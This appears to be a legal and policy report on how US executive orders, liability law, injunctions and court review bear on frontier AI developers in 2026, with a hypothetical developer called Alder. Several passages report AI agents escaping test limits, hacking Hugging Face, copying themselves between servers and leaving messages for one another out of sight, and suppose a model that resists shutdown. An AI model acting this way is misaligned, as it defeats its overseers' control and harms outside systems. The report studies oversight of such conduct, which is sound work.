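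By early December, no audit, common standard or finding of non-compliance under the Accord appears to have been made public, and the Force had not published its report. The clearest follow-up came from the Justice Department, which announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating the department's AI cases, setting enforcement priorities and acting as the department's main contact with the Force. The founding memo concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and gives the task force no role in inspecting developers' safeguards.

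### Displacing state laws

The executive branch built these voluntary arrangements while also trying to remove binding state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, and has folded the task force it set up in January into a new one.

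A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, but Congress can, and so can an agency using power that Congress gave it. Courts decide disputes over how far the preemption goes. In March 2026 the White House therefore sent Congress a legislative framework. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises it as preempting state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists requests in the framework about children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but none about the control of frontier models. On 4 December, lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption.

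If Congress preempted state laws such as SB 53 without replacing them, developers would no longer have to report critical incidents to California, and officials would depend more on what companies chose to disclose. A federal statute with its own reporting duties could instead give Washington information it now lacks. Meanwhile, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November that include state safety standards and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

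### Fast orders, little feedback

The executive branch can act much faster than most regulators. The Commerce Department's letter took effect the same evening, whereas a European fine requires a formal procedure first. But officials in Washington receive far less information, because no general federal law requires a frontier developer to report a safety incident, announce a training run or describe how it uses a model internally.

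Suppose one of Alder's agents starts copying itself between the company's servers in March, four months before release. Alder does not have to tell the federal government. If an employee tips off the White House, officials can phone the chief executive, and the Commerce Department can perhaps cut off foreign staff's access to the technology. Officials would probably have to rely on persuasion or a contested reading of emergency powers to make American engineers halt the training run.

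Developers also cannot know in advance what will provoke an order. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the government suspended the model anyway. If cooperation gives a company no protection and a report of a weakness can lead to an unexplained suspension, other developers may tell officials less, which would damage the only feedback a voluntary system has.

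Companies also have little ability to appeal. The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. The government published no test for ending the suspension, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ended because the danger had passed or because the company had made enough concessions.

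### Self-policing and its critics

The administration argues that burdensome regulation would slow American companies and help China. It also trusts developers to see the danger themselves. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters after the September meeting. A defender could add that engineers inside a company understand its models better than officials do, and that a test Congress writes into law might be obsolete within a year. According to the Accord, some of its terms may become law over time.

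OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 without a government order, which is some evidence for this view. However, OpenAI's longest stoppages came after its agents had escaped their limits. The Accord also does nothing about the race problem.

Some critics want binding rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires cannot be trusted to police themselves. Even Anthropic, in its statement on Fable 5, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

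Others worry more about the power officials already use. In *AI #167*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Mythos request the start of an era of "prior restraint". This is the legal term for the government forbidding publication in advance, which American courts rarely allow. He was alarmed when Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared AI oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Mowshowitz thinks such a system would hold back American developers unless China did the same. Just Security raises a separate concern about favouritism. The government never explained why it singled out Anthropic's models, so some people suspected that it was punishing a company it already disliked.

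A statute with published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal would address most of the complaints about secrecy and favouritism. Mowshowitz would still object if it worked like drug approval, because he opposes the delay as well as the discretion. But the government already exercises control without a statute, since the administration has kept one model off the market and asked a company to limit another. Transformer's article warns that Trump's supporters may accept this much discretion now, but will not if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

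## Can lawsuits restrain a developer before harm is done?

People harmed by an AI system can claim compensation from its developer under tort law, so a forward-looking manager will compare the cost of a safeguard with the damages it would avoid. A judge can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. In autumn 2026, several claimants asked American judges for injunctions to stop OpenAI or its rivals from training more capable models.

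### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims over accidents are for negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her a loss the law compensates. Suppose an agent belonging to Alder, the invented developer, escapes from a test and wipes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital can easily prove its loss, but it will find it harder to identify a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have used and to show that this safeguard would have contained the agent.

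Alder might reply that none of its rivals used the safeguard either. Judges consider industry practice but are not bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not yet carry them. The precedent is useful against companies in a race, which may all be skipping the same precaution.

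In a product liability claim, the claimant does not always have to prove carelessness, but she must show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect injured her. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In a Florida case, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A European Union directive covering products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 expressly includes software.

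Product liability law fits poorly when an agent escapes during testing, because the company may never have sold the model and the victim is not a customer. Negligence and anti-hacking laws fit better. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer in OpenAI's position from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The developer can still dispute that its model caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. The computer crime statute also covers only people who act "knowingly", and OpenAI may answer that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. The ban on the autonomy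 defence may not help LASST with this, because the claimant has to prove knowledge.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer with $100 billion in assets causes $10 trillion of harm, its victims can recover at most 1% of their losses. The shareholders lose their investment, but the law does not normally make them pay the rest.

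Suppose Alder has $100 billion and is planning a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a disaster. On average, that risk costs the world $10 billion and Alder $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance would save the world $5 billion on average, so it is clearly worth buying. But it would save Alder only $50 million, so a company that cared only about its own money would not buy it.

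A company's shareholders can lose its whole market value, which may exceed the assets in its accounts. If an accident wiped out a developer worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation expected for Anthropic, its shareholders would lose the equivalent of 15% of the $10 trillion in harm. This gives them a stronger motive for caution, but most of the harm still falls on other people. If a loss of control killed most of humanity, no court would remain to hear a claim.

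### Charging for near misses

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts also award them when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe, even if the developer was not malicious. The company would then pay for the larger risk it had taken as well as the harm it caused.

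In the example, Alder will never pay for $9.9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose its model also causes an average of ten small accidents, each costing $50 million, through the same kind of failure that could cause the disaster. If a court added $990 million to the damages for each small accident, Alder would face the full $10 billion. The $1 billion safeguard would then save Alder much more than it cost, provided that it also halved the number of small accidents. Weil would set the damages higher where preventing the small accident would have done more to prevent the large one.

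An award of $990 million is about 20 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages depend on harm that has not happened to anyone. The Court might be more likely to uphold them if a statute authorised them, because it was partly concerned that companies should have fair notice of penalties, but this is far from certain.

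The size of the award also depends on the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If Alder's expert puts it at one in 100,000 and the claimant's expert puts it at one in 1,000, the claimant's figure produces an award a hundred times larger. Neither expert can point to past catastrophes to support their estimate.

The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first and becoming known. With nearly a billion dollars at stake in each one, Alder would have a strong incentive to hide them, which could deprive regulators and courts of the reports they need. This seems the most serious objection for anyone who wants liability to support other forms of control, though heavy penalties for concealment would reduce the problem.

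### Making developers insure

A legislature could instead require developers to buy liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. The insurer would want to know how Alder tests and contains its models, and could charge more if the safeguards were poor. Alder would then pay for some of the risk in advance, and an outsider with money at stake would check its work. If every developer had to buy insurance, a careful company would not lose customers to an uninsured rival.

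The difficulty is again the size of the harm. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool if damages exceed that amount. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, less than 0.2% of $10 trillion. According to a complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

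Insurance could still work for accidents costing millions or a few billion dollars. But insurers have little claims history for AI agents, so early premiums would be partly guesswork, and an insured company may take less care because someone else pays. Insurers also compete for customers, so without a legal minimum for inspections, Alder could choose the insurer with the least demanding inspections.

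### What claimants have obtained

The families of people who died after using chatbots have brought some of the best-known cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The following May a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product insofar as they concerned its design. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

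In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over his suicide. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring at the time. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that they met senior members of OpenAI's legal team that same week to press for child safety. So it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the suit.

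OpenAI faces many similar claims. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, people have filed more than 30 suits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families and survivors have also sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. On 25 November OpenAI was still trying to have a court dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

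A copyright lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, led to a much larger payment. Authors sued over the company's use of pirated books. A judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain a model.

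The settlement was a small fraction of what Anthropic could have lost. Levy notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* that a jury can award up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. At that rate, the 480,000 works would have cost Anthropic $72 billion. Authors don't have to prove their losses on each book because copyright law sets a range of damages. A company has no comparable figure to rely on if an AI agent briefly enters its server.

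Court records in Bartz v. Anthropic contain some evidence that the prospect of liability can change a developer's behavior before anyone sues. Anthropic had become wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, and had started buying and scanning printed ones, before the lawsuit was filed. But it kept the pirated copies, and eventually paid to settle claims over them.

Meta's settlement over children's safety in August 2026 was larger still, at up to $18 billion. That is roughly a month of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate, and well above the $4 billion penalty that would make Alder wait for Birch. The sum alone does not show whether Meta's products have become safer. The settlement also came after years of complaints, whereas a developer may not get the chance to learn from repeated losses of control.

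### Internal documents

Once a suit is under way, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery can reach test results, logs and private messages that no reporting law covers, and a company that destroys them risks further penalties. State attorneys general can start gathering evidence before they sue, by issuing an investigative subpoena. In early August 2026, 15 of them directed OpenAI to preserve all material on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena later that month, and California served its own in the autumn.

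By the time California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the company had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but had told the state's investigators of more than 80, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These cases did not necessarily involve successful attacks, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident probably left most of them out.

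Companies don't always answer quickly when legally compelled to. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. Judges often let companies keep security details and trade secrets confidential, so officials elsewhere may never see them. A settlement usually ends discovery. Employees who expect lawyers to read their messages may also write less down, which would leave the company's directors less informed.

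### Could a judge stop a training run?

Nothing limits an injunction to products on sale. If the law that a claimant relies on covers the conduct, a judge can forbid a training run or an internal deployment, which regulators in Europe and California have no explicit power to do. Claimants asked for a range of orders in 2026:

| Date | Claimant | Defendants | Order sought on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
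| 28 September, in a suit begun in June | Florida's attorney general | OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| 29 September | LASST | OpenAI | No access to other people's systems without permission, and changes to unsafe development practices |
| October | Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
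| 12 November | Four non-profits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX | No systems more capable than each company's best current model |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI and its Foundation | Safe testing and development, and an end to the alleged public nuisance |

None of these suits appears to have led to a court order by early December. California's suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks themselves. The eight states mainly allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's June suit was also initially about harm to users, and the state added the breaches in its September motion.

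An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but a private claimant under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. This makes it hard for private claimants to sue over a disaster that has not happened. LASST says it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to educate people about the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, and the four non-profits make a similar claim. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case about a health insurer, provided the organisation did not spend the money merely to sue. Federal courts are stricter, which may help explain why both groups sued in state court.

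A statute can make it easier to sue. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has used it against the gas plant that powers an xAI data centre in Mississippi. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) reports that the case survived early attempts to end it. Cutting a data centre's power would be an indirect way to stop a training run, but a judge can check a permit more easily than a claim about an AI model's intentions.

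Florida's motion relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own leaders as evidence of danger. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists some of them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Florida argues that the defendants have in effect endorsed the injunction. These statements make it hard for OpenAI to dismiss the danger as imaginary. But Florida must show that OpenAI is breaking present law, and an executive who asks for industry-wide rules has not admitted that.

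Before granting an order early in a case, judges usually ask whether the claimant is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and how much the order would hurt the defendant. Past breaches are good evidence that agents may enter other people's computers again, but weaker evidence that the next model will cause a catastrophe. Claimants therefore probably have a better chance of getting an order about how OpenAI tests its agents than one freezing development.

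A freeze would also be hard to word. If a judge forbade Alder to develop anything "more capable" than its best current model, and Alder retrained that model to resist hijacking but it also got better at mathematics, it would be unclear whether Alder had broken the order. The eight states' condition is no easier to apply, because researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned with human values. The judge could appoint an expert to monitor compliance and fine a company that disobeyed, but the expert would need a clear rule to check. LASST's first request is much simpler, because it only requires checking whether an agent had permission to enter a system.

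The Florida law behind the state's motion allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that one would bind OpenAI elsewhere. A judge in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, could more easily bind the company outside Florida.

At least two lawsuits have asked courts to restrain OpenAI, and neither halted its work. In 2023, a proposed class action asked a federal court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and their further development until the company had put safeguards in place, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. A Hawaii resident later sought an order keeping ChatGPT out of his state. He writes in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI called the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument has some force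 against a request to freeze a whole industry, but much less against a claim that a company's agents broke into someone's computers.

Judges may also take too long to rule. Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November, more than six weeks after the state filed it, and OpenAI's 11-day pause in training was long over. A voluntary pause can make an order less likely, because the company can tell the judge that it has already dealt with the danger.

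Apple got a faster result in a dispute over trade secrets. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, and at a hearing on 14 October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued, and the judge can enforce that agreement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple was relying on well-established law to protect its own information, and the judge still thought part of its request went too far. If the judge first made clear that the alternative was an order, a claimant worried about escaping agents might get a similar undertaking from OpenAI, such as keeping its most capable models off the internet during tests.

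## When do courts overrule boards and governments?

Courts also check the other controllers by deciding whether directors, officials or legislators acted within their powers. Judges do not normally decide whether those actions were wise or safe.

### OpenAI's founding mission

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business on the charity. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the sum at up to $134 billion.

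The trial opened in spring 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed all of Musk's claims.

Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates, counted back from his suit, as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and OpenAI replied that a former insider should have known much earlier. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which does not appear to have ruled by early December.

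The case therefore settled very little about whether a court will hold a company to its founding mission, but it shows how a deadline for suing can protect a company that changes its purpose gradually. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019. If the three-year deadline had started running then, a donor would have had to sue by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, when the business still looked fairly small.

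A state attorney general is better placed to bring such a case. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable property and does not have to show that he donated any of it. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring in return for written terms. A future suit would probably have a better chance if it relied on those terms rather than on the founders' 2015 promises.

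### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential to it.

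Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To win such a claim, a claimant has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without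 the speech.

Lin thought the government's own words made its motive plain. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement. Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, complained in it of the company's hostility "through the press". Michael was also negotiating with Anthropic, and two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal.

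She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system. Congress wrote the law for covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the law requires, and Anthropic had no chance to reply before the measures took effect. The government conceded that no statute allowed it to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company.

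Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is on the military's systems. The Pentagon then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The same evidence shows that Anthropic's safety terms gave it little control, because the bans were only promises in a contract and the company could not observe whether the military kept them.

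### A different answer in Washington

Anthropic had less success before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard its challenge under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026).

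On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute before them covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Training Claude to refuse certain tasks fit that definition, even if Anthropic's intentions were good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the statute before them did not require a bad motive. But they also rejected Anthropic's free speech and fair procedure claims, so the two courts disagree about more than the wording of two statutes.

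Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since appeals courts deny most such requests. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

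For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban. Lin never questioned the government's right to buy from someone else if it dislikes a developer's safety terms. However, the government cannot easily cut the developer off from unrelated customers. This limit matters commercially because Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, whereas the company feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

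The D.C. Circuit's reading is harder on safety-minded developers because a company that trains its model to refuse some military tasks risks exclusion for doing so. But the same reading could help an official who worries about loss of control. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is a supply chain risk, the Pentagon may be able to remove an unreliable model without proving that anyone intended harm.

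### Challenges to state AI laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination rather than loss of control. It would have required companies that build or use AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to avoid discriminating. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act would force it to build the state's opinions into its model, Grok. The Justice Department joined the suit and argued that the act was discriminatory because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

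Colorado then repealed the act and the case ended, apparently without a ruling on either argument, so it set no precedent for other states. The suit may have hastened the repeal, but it is hard to say by how much, because legislators had already postponed the act under pressure from industry.

xAI has also challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. No suit appears to have challenged SB 53, California's frontier AI law, or New York's RAISE Act by early December. Developers may see little reason to attack laws that mostly require them to describe their own policies.

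If someone sued over SB 53, their main argument would probably be compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Judges are more skeptical of laws that make companies give opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

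SB 53's incident reports are mostly factual, so the duty to file them should be fairly safe from a court challenge. The duty to publish a safety framework is more vulnerable, because a developer has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk, and developers disagree about how to do that. California could reply that each company writes its own framework and need not adopt the state's opinion. If a court struck down the duty to publish, a developer could withdraw its framework, and the attorney general would then have no published text to enforce under SB 53.

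The argument that federal law preempts state law is weaker while Congress has no frontier AI statute. Federal law displaces state law if Congress says so, if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or if Congress has regulated a field so fully that it leaves states no room. The Justice Department could argue instead that California's law burdens trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

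### Is releasing a model speech?

An order that blocks a model's release may count as a prior restraint, a ban on publication that American judges presume unconstitutional even when officials cite national security. On that basis, the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971.

Courts can set the presumption aside when the danger is large enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. An order against releasing a model's weights would likewise achieve nothing once copies were in circulation.

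Courts have not decided whether a model is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that requiring a license to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement. Nobody reads a model's weights to learn from them, as programmers do with source code. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies said she was not yet prepared to treat them as speech.

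The government's reason for restricting an AI model may matter more than whether courts classify the model's output as speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about what people said in the videos. By analogy, an order is more likely to survive in court if it concerns a model's ability to break into computers than if it concerns the model's political answers.

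### Who interprets an agency's powers

Before considering constitutional questions, judges usually ask whether a statute gives the agency the power it used. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

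This matters for AI because officials are relying on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as stopping foreign saboteurs or controlling weapons exports. Under *Chevron*, an agency could have read an ambiguous phrase broadly and expected some deference. *Loper Bright* still leaves agencies some room. Judges still defer to officials on many questions of fact, Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, and a judge reading a statute independently may adopt a broad meaning, as the D.C. Circuit majority did with "manipulate".

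### An order against Alder

Suppose the Commerce Department orders Alder, the hypothetical developer, not to release its new model in July, because tests show the model resists shutdown. Alder asks a judge to set the order aside.

| Alder's argument | The order is stronger if | The order is weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| No statute allows it | Congress has given the department power over dangerous models | Officials rely on export law to stop sales to Americans |
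| It is a prior restraint | It concerns what the model can do, and expires soon unless a judge extends it | It concerns what the model says, or has no end date |
| The procedure was unfair | Alder saw the evidence and could reply, or the danger was truly urgent | Alder received an unexplained letter |
| It is retaliation | Officials treat similar models alike | Alder had just criticised the administration |
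| The reasons are arbitrary | Officials recorded the tests and considered milder measures | They wrote their reasons after announcing the decision |

At present, the order's weakest point would be that no statute clearly allows it. If the department used export law, which is largely exempt from ordinary judicial review, Alder would have to rely mainly on its constitutional arguments. Documented tests showing that a model evades shutdown would help officials answer those arguments, and a judge would probably let a short order stand while she examined the tests.

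An order to halt training might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than an order against release, because a training run communicates nothing to the public. Alder could reply that it has to train a model before it can publish one, much as a newspaper needs a press. No court appears to have decided this question. If courts reject Alder's argument, the Constitution would restrict governments least when they regulate training and internal deployment, though existing statutes give them the least power there.

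Even a successful challenge may take too long to help the company. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a court, but the export order against the company's Fable 5 model lasted only 18 days.

### What review costs and what it protects

Courts can strike down a safety measure that is justified on its merits. If Commerce were correct about Alder's model but had given the company no notice, a judge might set the order aside, and the model could go on sale the next day. A ruling that SB 53 unconstitutionally compels speech would do harm more slowly, by reducing what regulators learn. Officials who expect to lose in court may also wait too long for better evidence.

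Judges can limit the damage. If an agency's only mistakes are procedural, a judge can send the decision back for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit did this with the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a military company. Lin refused to do the same with the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic because she had found them unlawful in substance and found no demonstrated security risk in blocking them. Judges can also read secret evidence in private and hear an urgent case within days.

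One reason to accept the remaining drawbacks of court review is that officials can be wrong about what they control. The Pentagon designated Anthropic while claiming that the company could interfere with Claude mid-operation, and retreated from the claim only after Anthropic sued and submitted evidence. An agency that expects to face a judge has a reason to check such claims before it acts.

Court review also protects people who warn about AI. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a warning a government should want to hear. In a brief supporting the company, 38 employees of major AI companies said that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. If officials can cripple a developer for its safety terms, other developers will be tempted to drop theirs and keep quiet about the risks.

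The balance of risks is different in a real emergency. If a judge wrongly leaves a two-week ban in place, the developer loses two weeks of sales, but if she wrongly lifts it and the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody may be able to recall the model. Courts therefore have good reason to let a short emergency order stand until the hearing, even on fairly thin evidence, and to demand much more evidence from officials who want to extend it.

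## What did each layer do when AI agents escaped their tests in 2026?

No regulator or judge could have given OpenAI an emergency order while its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were. OpenAI itself did not find out until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet.

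An accident investigator using Leveson's approach would ask who was responsible for keeping the agents inside the test, what those people believed at the time, and which orders they gave or failed to give.

### Warnings before the attack

By late May, agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply software. An OpenAI team noticed some of this and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the main public source for what its staff knew.

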